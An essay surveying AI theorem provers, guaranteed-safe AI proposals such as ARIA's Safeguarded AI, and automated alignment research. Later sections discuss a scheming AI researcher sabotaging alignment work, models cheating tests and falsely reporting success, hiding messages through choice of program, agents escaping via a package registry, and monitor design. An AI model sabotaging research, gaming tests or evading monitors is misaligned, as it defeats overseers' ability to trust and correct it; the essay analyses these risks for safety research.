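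Events have supported Kosoy's claim about theorems and also her critic's claim about techniques. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes how a new version of Google DeepMind's Gemini outperformed the company's AlphaProof within a year. AlphaProof and its companion system had solved four of six Olympiad problems in two to three days, after experts translated them into formal languages. The new Gemini solved five of six from the original text within the contest's 4.5 hours. Google DeepMind had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use theorem-proving data, and planned to offer a version to paying subscribers. Luong and Lockhart don't say how much came from AlphaProof, but training on proofs had clearly improved a general product.

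Training on mathematics can also improve other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available language model, on mathematics problems alone. When they used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, the model's score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 on a test of graduate-level science, from 29.7 to 40.6 on coding, and from 10.0 to 28.2 on questions about a conversation. When they instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, its coding and conversation scores fell. The reinforcement learning resembles the training of a prover, since an automatic check decides the reward in both cases.

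However, the model had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and the problems had final answers rather than formal proofs. A proof-only system has no knowledge of science or conversation that training on mathematics could improve. If its weights leaked, they would be of little use for anything but proofs, so mainly the training methods would need to be kept secret.

The leading projects did not keep their methods secret. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's methods in *Nature* in November 2025, and Numina-Lean-Agent's developers released their whole system. Kosoy's conditions therefore remain untested, but this doesn't refute her, because she never defended such projects.

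General models can already write long Lean proofs, which weakens the objection to starting a private project now, because a small secretive group would have little to teach the companies that train those models. For the same reason, the group would have less to offer theorists. Anthropic reports that agents using three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A theorist with a precise conjecture can now try it on a general model for the price of a subscription, so a separate prover would be worth the expense mainly to someone who doesn't trust the general model.

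## The view that proofs should certify software and AI systems

Kosoy and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a prover would help alignment theory. Other researchers want provers mainly to guarantee that a particular program, machine or AI controller will not do particular kinds of harm. Much of this work can be done without a theory of agents. There is also plenty to prove, because every program in use has properties that its owners would like to be sure of.

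### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose the most ambitious version. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. The software comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy a given specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses covered modest properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro would require such a proof from every powerful AI, and would have manufacturers build chips that can't run code without one.

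Tegmark and Omohundro describe how requiring proofs of safety could stop terrorists who use AI to make and release a deadly virus. An AI that designs molecules would have to prove that its design is safe for people. DNA synthesis machines would need a proof of safety before starting, as would drones before taking off. Data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs, and factories would sell only chips with these checks built in. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips and their supply chains.

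Someone who wants proof-carrying code has to discover an algorithm, write a specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people, with help from AI, and expect AI to do the rest. They are optimistic about the proofs because good programmers build large programs from small parts, each with its own reason for working. If finding a proof of length n takes 2ⁿ attempts, two proofs of length 20 take about two million attempts, while one proof of length 40 takes about a trillion.

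A proof-only system could write the proofs and perhaps the code. It couldn't discover most of the algorithms, because a method for recognising pedestrians, for example, can't be derived from the axioms of mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to learn such algorithms from data, and other AI tools to convert them into ordinary code that is easier to verify. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better at learning algorithms, not at running them. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, predicts that human-readable software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

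Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AI, and support this claim with Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, if a safety property holds in every situation consistent with a system's description, it can be proved from that description. So if no proof exists, some situation consistent with the description violates the property, and a hostile AI may find it.

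But that situation may be impossible in reality, because T may leave out the fact that prevents it. If a description of a bank vault doesn't mention the thickness of the door, nobody can prove from it that burglars will stay out, however thick the door is. The theorem also puts no limit on the length of the proof. One can settle any question about a finite computer by checking all its states, but a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that owners without a proof can rarely rule out a flaw.

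### A power-grid controller in three parts

Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which sets out a more flexible plan. It divides the task between a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification in that world model, by proving either that harm never happens or that its probability stays below some limit.

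Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a programme at ARIA, suggests balancing an electricity grid as one application. The current in Britain's grid should alternate 50 times a second. It slows down when demand exceeds supply, and speeds up when supply exceeds demand. Let x be the deviation from 50. A very simple world model is

```
x′ = x + k(u − d),   where |d| ≤ D
```

Here x′ is the deviation a few seconds later, u is the power that the controller adds or removes, and d is an unexpected rise in demand or loss of supply. D is the largest such change that engineers consider possible, and k measures how strongly an imbalance affects the frequency. Writing this line requires a lot of world knowledge, because k depends on which machines are connected that day and D depends on which power stations could fail together.

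The specification might be that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Whoever writes it has to know what frequencies the equipment tolerates and what else could go wrong. A controller could satisfy this specification by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. Dalrymple gives a more general specification, which requires that the AI's control have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. That would cover the case of the city, but the world model would have to include hospitals and home ventilators, and somebody would have to define harm.

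Now suppose a trained network π reads the deviation and chooses u = π(x). The verifier has to prove that

```
|x + k·π(x)| + kD ≤ 0.5   whenever |x| ≤ 0.5
```

The first term is the size of the next deviation if there is no surprise, and kD is the most that a surprise can add. If the inequality holds and the grid starts within the limits, then by induction it stays within them. Once people fill in k, D and the network's parameters, the problem is pure mathematics, and a proof-only system could work on it without any knowledge of electricity.

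Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar system for this part of the job. Their agent would interact only with a theorem prover and add facts to a formal library. It would also read mathematics and computer science in ordinary language, so it isn't quite a proof-only system. They expect it to know little else about the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power. For complicated world models, they would instead use language models or learn from data, and have human experts audit the result where possible.

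How much a safety proof guarantees about the grid depends on how accurate the model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the controller acts every four seconds and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 98 percent for a day but below 0.04 percent for a year, though the actual probability may be much higher.

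One remedy is to prove less at a time. In a design that Dalrymple describes, before each action of the advanced controller, a fast verifier must prove that a simpler backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. This lets the advanced controller be as complicated as its designers like. However, the proof that the backup can recover uses the same k and D, so the backup may fail as well if two large power stations fail together and D allowed for only one.

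### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA backed the approach with £59 million. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. General AI models would do most of the work. Some would help experts write world models, others would search for proofs, and another would be specially trained as a controller whose safety could be proved. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate such a system in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

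Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that an agreement to do this could be stable if the method ended the danger from rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

The programme set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning, and ARIA's call for applications (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA then abandoned the competition. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have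 won.

Nora Ammann, who had become the programme's director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Under it, the £18 million goes to open-source tools that let people and large numbers of AI agents write and check models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

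Its first focus is cybersecurity, which is more urgent now that AI is making attacks easier. Earlier American work had shown that verified software can withstand expert attackers, but the human effort of proving grew steeply with the size of the system. AI may remove that obstacle. Dalrymple also said in the interview that results come faster in information technology. His leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose parts now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. ARIA has since offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity, mostly for three to six teams at roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

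Neither ARIA's reasons nor its new plan implies that modelling the physical world has failed, and energy systems remain on Ammann's list of later applications. But the programme has moved further from the idea of a special prover, and now relies on whatever general models the leading companies produce. Ammann lists as an open question whether these models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because that affects how much help people can get from them. A proof-only system was meant to depend much less on steerability for its safety.

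### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. Dalrymple was more cautious about timing, but predicted that people would eventually model all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) thinks that nothing like this is possible in the near term for the threats that matter most.

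Dickson illustrates what formal methods achieve today with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used them to show that its landing software had no internal bugs, but proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating it inside a whole human body for years, while the leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. With chatbots, it isn't clear whom to simulate, because whether an answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

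Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model must include everything that can happen, but it may also include things that can't. In the grid example, engineers only have to choose a D that demand never exceeds, not predict demand itself. The same argument answers Dickson's worry about measuring the exact starting conditions. The grid proof covers every starting deviation between −0.5 and 0.5, so engineers don't need to know which one is correct.

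This caution makes some safe systems fail the test. If engineers choose D so large that kD exceeds 0.5, no controller can pass, even if a surprise of that size never happens. The problem is worst where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow each person a range of behaviour, and that the proof should cover all of it. This works for the total electricity demand of a million households, which has usable limits. But if a reader might do anything with a chatbot's answer, only a chatbot that never answers can pass. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small errors don't grow out of control.

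In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that models can be cautious enough to be sound and still prove anything useful. That objection is too strong as a general claim, since Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-written models for aircraft controllers, but it is much more plausible for biology, as the example of DNA synthesis shows. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane rather than a whole body, but the check would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss other kinds of harm, such as a sequence that someone could put into bacteria to make them produce a toxin.

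In another comment, Omohundro proposed that a biosafety board write a list of permitted sequences. The DNA machine would then need only a proof that it makes only those sequences. This is a much better target for a prover, because the board's list contains all the biology. It is also a retreat from the 2023 paper, in which an AI had to prove that its new molecules were safe for people.

Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, an Oxford researcher with ARIA funding, replied that the 2024 framework allows specifications that include probabilities of harm. That is true, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who offer a way to be sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

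Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good models are possible. If an AI can endanger humanity, they say, it must be able to plan reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan.

Their better reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that they write theirs down. A regulator can ask why D has a certain value, and a monitor can raise an alarm when a surprise exceeds it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while the model is right, which the monitor helps to check. His stronger complaint is that supporters use closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that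 it is important.

Ammann answers that protecting power grids, hardware and software would block many of the ways a hostile AI or person could do great damage. Software is the best case for proof, since much of its world model consists of the rules of a programming language and a list of what attackers can do. That list can still be wrong, as it could have been for the package registry through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

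Even with a correct list, many programs can meet the same specification, and a hostile AI could use its choice among them to hide a message or a trick. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit, as in Yudkowsky's box. Software specifications rarely have a unique solution. People could create one by asking for the shortest program, and the first alphabetically if there is a tie, but the AI would then have to prove that every shorter program fails. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting the number of acceptable programs. Picking one of N programs conveys at most log₂ N bits, or about ten bits for a thousand programs.

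## The view that general models should do the work, with theory as a check

ARIA gave up on paying for specialised models because general ones were improving quickly. Some alignment researchers go further and would give most of the work to general models. These models already prove research-level theorems, and unlike a proof-only system, they can also read papers, explain arguments and run experiments.

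Explanation matters more as machine proofs get harder to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to optimisation problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was meant to guarantee, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. A proof-only system could have given her formal code but no such explanation.

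General models can also do experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and testing them. For every fault, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Every fault also had public benchmarks, and the longer version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate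 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Resolution's plan

Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, wants to automate the open-ended part as well. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who put the debate theorem into Lean in 2023 and was later chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another is Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

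The founders worry that AI companies learn about alignment mostly by testing current models. In an interview Tom Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving recalled working on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when the team then trained it on poetry, it wrote racist poems. Irving grants that better models may carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably, but he doesn't want to depend on that when AI passes human ability. Theorists can write down a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system even though nobody can yet test a real one.

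Theory is also useful in automated research as a quick way to discard bad ideas, because AI agents can generate far more ideas than people can assess. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. Like Marblestone, Irving thinks automatic checking helps in training AI on proofs, so theory may be easier to automate than experiments. But the founders expect their models to do mostly informal mathematics, which a proof assistant's kernel does not check.

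The theorems they want have roughly this form:

```
If the training process satisfies A, then
P(unsafe behaviour) ≤ ε   whenever n ≥ N
```

Here n measures the amount of training and data, and ε is an acceptably small probability. A might be, for example, the assumption that training always finds something close to the best available strategy. Theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove them under assumptions like A, not for neural networks themselves, and then to change how developers train networks so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

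This is a much weaker claim than the one about the power-grid controller, whose proof used the network's actual parameters. If A is false for a real network, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even if A is true, N may be more training than is feasible. Irving mainly wants such results for choosing between algorithms. He hopes to show a company, with both a proof and a small experiment, that one training method overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't. The company would then try the better one at full scale.

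### A flaw that neither debater could find

Irving's best example of theory and experiment correcting each other comes from scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. One such method is debate, in which AIs are trained to win arguments before a judge. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that the AIs will learn to be honest.

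At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate with people in place of the AIs. They argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways the dishonest side could win and fixed them one by one until she reached one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw. The dishonest one replied that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

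Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and a simple model shows why it is hard to refute. Suppose the argument has n steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. If the honest debater has to pick a step at random, the judge finds the mistake with probability 1/n, or 1 percent for an argument with 100 steps. The calculation doesn't depend on the debaters being human, so it also applies to AIs of any strength that can write arguments whose flaws neither side can find. Irving thinks the problem could affect every form of scalable oversight and knows of no good solution.

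In this case an experiment revealed the problem, and theory showed how widely it might apply. Experiments with AI debaters could easily have missed the problem. Irving said in June 2026 that models lost accuracy after a couple of turns, while people can argue for hours.

Experiments can also reveal problems that a proof misses. A theorist might prove that a debate has a Nash equilibrium in which the honest side wins, but Resolution's founders point out that this is useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium. Trying to train the debaters might expose this problem.

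Suppose that one in a hundred methods proposed by an AI works, that experiments reject 90 percent of the bad ones, and that no check rejects a good one. About one in eleven of the methods that pass the experiments then works. If theory rejects 90 percent of the remaining bad ones, about half of the methods left work. But this requires the two checks to make different mistakes. If the theorem and the experiment both assume that judges can recognise a valid step, a method that fails because judges can't recognise one will pass both checks.

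The founders concede that their theories will be simplified, so an experiment could always add to the confidence that a formal proof gives. That is hard to reconcile with their line about a thousand experiments, at least for proofs that a method works. A proof that a method fails can be more useful, because there is little reason to spend computing time on a method that fails even under assumptions that favour it. Irving wants Resolution to publish such obstacles as readily as successes, because they could also support the case for slowing AI down.

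### Choosing what to prove

The founders agree with the sceptics from MIRI that research takes judgement. They write that researchers must judge which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say that current models "certainly do not possess" this judgement to the same degree as the best human researchers.

Irving's answer is to have people invent definitions while models propose conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests. This is Kosoy's loop with a general model in place of the dedicated prover. Irving hopes that the missing definitions are fairly simple, since few strong mathematicians have looked for them, and that some could bring progress within six months or a year.

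Irving would like, for instance, a toy model of modern AI training in which a system learns from human data, generates new data, trains on that, and repeats. A good toy model should reproduce subliminal learning, which researchers have already seen in real models. In one case, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. If the toy model reproduced this effect, theorists could use it to study which training methods pass on unwanted traits. Irving's hope is plausible for a young field, but the only way to test it is to look for the definitions.

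Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than experiments because it has no reliable signal of progress. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work. On that view, Chen and colleagues automated the easier part, since people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. He also thinks anyone who automated conceptual research well would have more or less solved alignment. If so, the plan depends most on models doing conceptual research well, which they currently can't.

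In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says he joined partly to try using AI to speed up the team's research, though he is unsure how much AI will help with this kind of work. The team, which also includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, will continue MIRI's research on the theory of minds. Its projects include a theory of concepts, a theory of trust and better foundations for game theory. Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automation might also improve general AI, though his best guess is that it won't. He adds that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else Resolution does.

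Gillen thinks that agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying it. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years and also wants AI development to slow down now, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the technical problem. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of their public debate, Yudkowsky said that current institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

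### Honest research that still misleads

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. All the authors worked at the AI Security Institute, and two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution.

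They imagine each generation of AI helping to study the next. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some of the work is "crisp", such as proving a theorem, because experts agree on what counts as success. Much of the rest is "fuzzy". Nobody can safely give a superintelligent model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and their judgments of how much these reveal may be systematically wrong.

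Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI can also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Models also overstate their results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

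Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10 percent. Formal proof doesn't solve this, because ten valid theorems can share one false assumption about training.

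Most sciences correct such errors by trying again. Irving says that when AlphaGo's developers trained it against itself, it sometimes seemed superhuman and then lost badly to a person. They noticed and adjusted the training. After a failure of alignment, there may be no second attempt. Irving imagines that the builders of superintelligent models fail 20 percent of the time at making them capable and 20 percent of the time at making them aligned. The first kind of failure sets them back one generation of models, while the second lets a model take over the world. At that rate, the chance of getting through five generations without a takeover is about one in three.

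### If the researcher is misaligned

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI is honest. Bowkis and colleagues also say the plan could fail if a scheming model sabotaged the research, but they set that case aside to focus on honest mistakes. Their version of automated research requires that the first AI researcher is not scheming.

A general model that reads alignment papers learns what the research is for, and may infer that the results will determine how people train its successors. It could then mislead researchers without writing a false proof, by proposing a definition of safety that leaves out one dangerous case, running a slightly weaker experiment than the one requested, or falsely reporting that a promising idea had failed. A proof-only system was meant to avoid this risk, since it would have no information about what its theorems were for.

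Researchers can make this harder. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the operating system kept the final benchmark out of the agents' reach, whatever their motives, and a monitor had to approve their code before each training run. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so a hidden goal in that model could have affected both the agents and the monitor. A monitor from another company would be a better check, though it too would probably have learned from much of the same text.

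Using a proof-only system instead of the general model to write proofs would reduce the risk of sabotage very little, because a kernel already checks formal proofs from any source. The general model could still sabotage the definitions, the experiments, the explanations and the choice of what to study next. To remove that risk, people would have to do all of this work themselves, and this is where Resolution most needs faster help.

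## Whether strong mathematics is possible without world knowledge

It is far from certain that anyone could build a strong proof-only system, though supporters and critics tend to accept that someone could and argue mostly about its uses. Programs that learn from axioms alone have so far proved little more than textbook exercises, while the systems that settled well-known open problems in 2026 had first learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

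How much a prover must learn about the world depends on which texts it needs for training. An algebra textbook contains very little about data centres or human weaknesses, and a formal library contains even less. If strong mathematics requires textbooks but not news sites or operating system source code, a prover could still know fairly little about the world.

### Learning from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman et al., 2024) describes Minimo, a network that starts with random parameters and the axioms of one small subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It writes conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on the results, aiming for conjectures that it can only just prove. At first it fails to prove most of them. But a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may happen to prove 2 + 1 = 3, so the program also trains on that attempt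 as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this extra training, it soon turned to easy conjectures.

After five rounds, Minimo's longest proofs had grown from 5 steps to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game, although it had never trained on them. Only the last version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction.

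Minimo had no means of distinguishing deep conjectures from long ones. Its group theory conjecture with the longest proof was a trivial fact padded with repeated multiplications by the identity element. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without training on human games, didn't have this problem because the rules of a game define winning, whereas the axioms of mathematics don't specify which theorems are worth proving.

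Minimo also started every proof from the axioms instead of reusing earlier theorems. If a proof needs 30 lemmas, and each one after the first uses the previous lemma twice, the proof takes about 60 steps with reuse. Without reuse, it has to include the proof of the first lemma 2²⁹ times (more than 500 million).

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a program that builds its own library of theorems. The program starts with three axioms of propositional logic and one rule, which derives B from A and A → B. After each round of search, it adds to the library theorems that aren't special cases of others and that it still has difficulty proving again. It can then use each of these as a single step in later proofs. After six rounds, the program had found tens of thousands of theorems, including 30 percent of a set of 30 textbook problems,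 and its library held 38 theorems.

OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23 percent of the same problems with one attempt at each. That isn't a fair contest, since the program had searched for far longer. The more interesting result is that GPT-5 did better when it could use the program's lemmas. One of them was

```
(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))
```

GPT-5 used this seemingly pointless lemma, which isn't among the textbook problems, to prove A → (¬A → B) after earlier failing to do so. So a learner can find useful lemmas without human examples. Propositional logic is a tiny subject, though, and a truth table can settle any statement in it. Ota and colleagues have not yet tried their method on arithmetic or set theory. They also used very little computing power by current standards, with a small network and about 1.4 million search steps per round, so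 the result is weak evidence about the limits of the approach.

### Geometry from random diagrams

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 shows how much synthetic data can achieve in a richer subject, geometry. A geometry problem often becomes easy once someone adds the right point to the diagram, and the system's neural networks suggest such points. A separate program, the symbolic engine, then applies fixed rules to deduce what follows from the enlarged diagram.

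The same engine produces the training data. It takes a random diagram, derives every fact it can, and traces each fact back to the points and assumptions that its proof needs. If the proof needs a point that the statement doesn't mention, the network gets an example of a useful point to add. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes generating about 300 million theorems this way without starting from any human problem.

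The finished system solved 42 of 50 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the average gold medallist would solve 40.9. The engine alone solved 16, and OpenAI's o1, a general model of the time, solved none. The full system did not learn entirely without human text, because it combined several networks, some of which had already learned from mathematical writing. It solved 38 problems when it used the setup of the first AlphaGeometry, whose network trained from scratch.

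Chervonyi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network. Both had about 3 billion parameters and trained on the synthetic theorems, but one had first trained on public mathematical datasets. The one with the earlier training did better at first, but after 200 billion tokens (fragments of text) the two did about equally well on the Olympiad problems. They suggested slightly different points, so using both worked better than using either alone.

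This is the best evidence that a prover can do without human prose, but geometry is unusually favourable because a short list of human-written rules can generate endless examples. No such generator exists for mathematics as a whole. Even within geometry, the system couldn't express six of the eight problems it failed to solve, because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points.

### Where human text enters AlphaProof

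AlphaProof works in Lean, so it can attempt almost any kind of mathematics. Google DeepMind describes it as a system that trains itself, which is true of its most important stage but not of the whole. With figures from the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the training goes as follows:

1. The network learns to predict 300 billion tokens of text. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this text consists of computer code and mathematical writing. Human prose enters the prover directly here.
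2. The network studies 300,000 examples that pair a position in a formal proof with the next step a person took. The examples are formal, but people wrote the proofs and chose the definitions.
3. A separate Gemini model translates about a million human-written problems into Lean, with several versions of each, which produces 80 million formal statements. The prover doesn't see the original prose, but it works on problems that people considered worth setting.
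4. The prover searches for a proof or disproof of each statement. If a step splits the goal into several parts, it has to prove all of them. Lean checks the result, and every success becomes training data. No new human text enters.
5. When a problem is especially hard, the system generates variations of it and trains on those until it can solve the original.

People also helped at the 2024 Olympiad, by translating the problems into formal language. The three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof; in one, the answer was all pairs of numbers with a certain property. According to the developers, quoted by a reader in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model that could also run Python code. The developers asked it for hundreds of candidates, which included the correct answer every time.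 A proof-only system would have had to find the answers itself.

Developers could remove a lot of this human material without giving up the method. They could do the translation in step 3 once and give a new network only the formal statements, with arbitrary labels in place of names. Mistakes in translation would do little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement to prove or disprove. Developers would also have to drop step 1 or limit it to formal text. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't report how well AlphaProof performs without step 1. The network might just take longer to learn, as the untrained one did in geometry, or it might find so few proofs in step 4 that it has almost nothing to learn from.

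Later specialised provers have mostly continued to train on human-written material. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover by the start-up Harmonic that starts as a language model already trained on text and then learns from proofs it finds by search. *NanoProof* (2026) trains a prover on 92,927 proofs from Mathlib, along with other public data. The prover solved 50.8 percent of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, with up to 16 attempts at each. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, little enough for a university group to experiment with training data.

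General models have a large lead when the task begins with prose. *AIProver* (2026) reports a test in which systems formalised 771 pieces of research mathematics. Three specialised models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produced complete and faithful proofs for at most 0.4 percent of them. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 managed 41.9 percent, and 79.8 percent with the best additional tooling. The specialised models had to answer in a single turn, while Claude Code could work as an agent, so part of the gap comes from the setup. The test is also weak evidence about proving ability alone, since a proof-only system couldn't read the questions.

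### How general models found the results of 2026

The year's main results came from general models, which usually found an argument in prose and used Lean only afterwards, if at all.

| Month | Result | System | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728, on divisibility | GPT-5.2 Pro | Aristotle checked the argument afterwards |
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians checked the prose; OpenAI's announcement mentions no Lean proof |
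| May | 9 of 353 open Erdős problems | Google DeepMind agent | The problems were already in formal language |
| August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | The model wrote Lean proofs after the manuscripts |
| October | More than 700 manuscripts | Unreleased OpenAI model | Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs |

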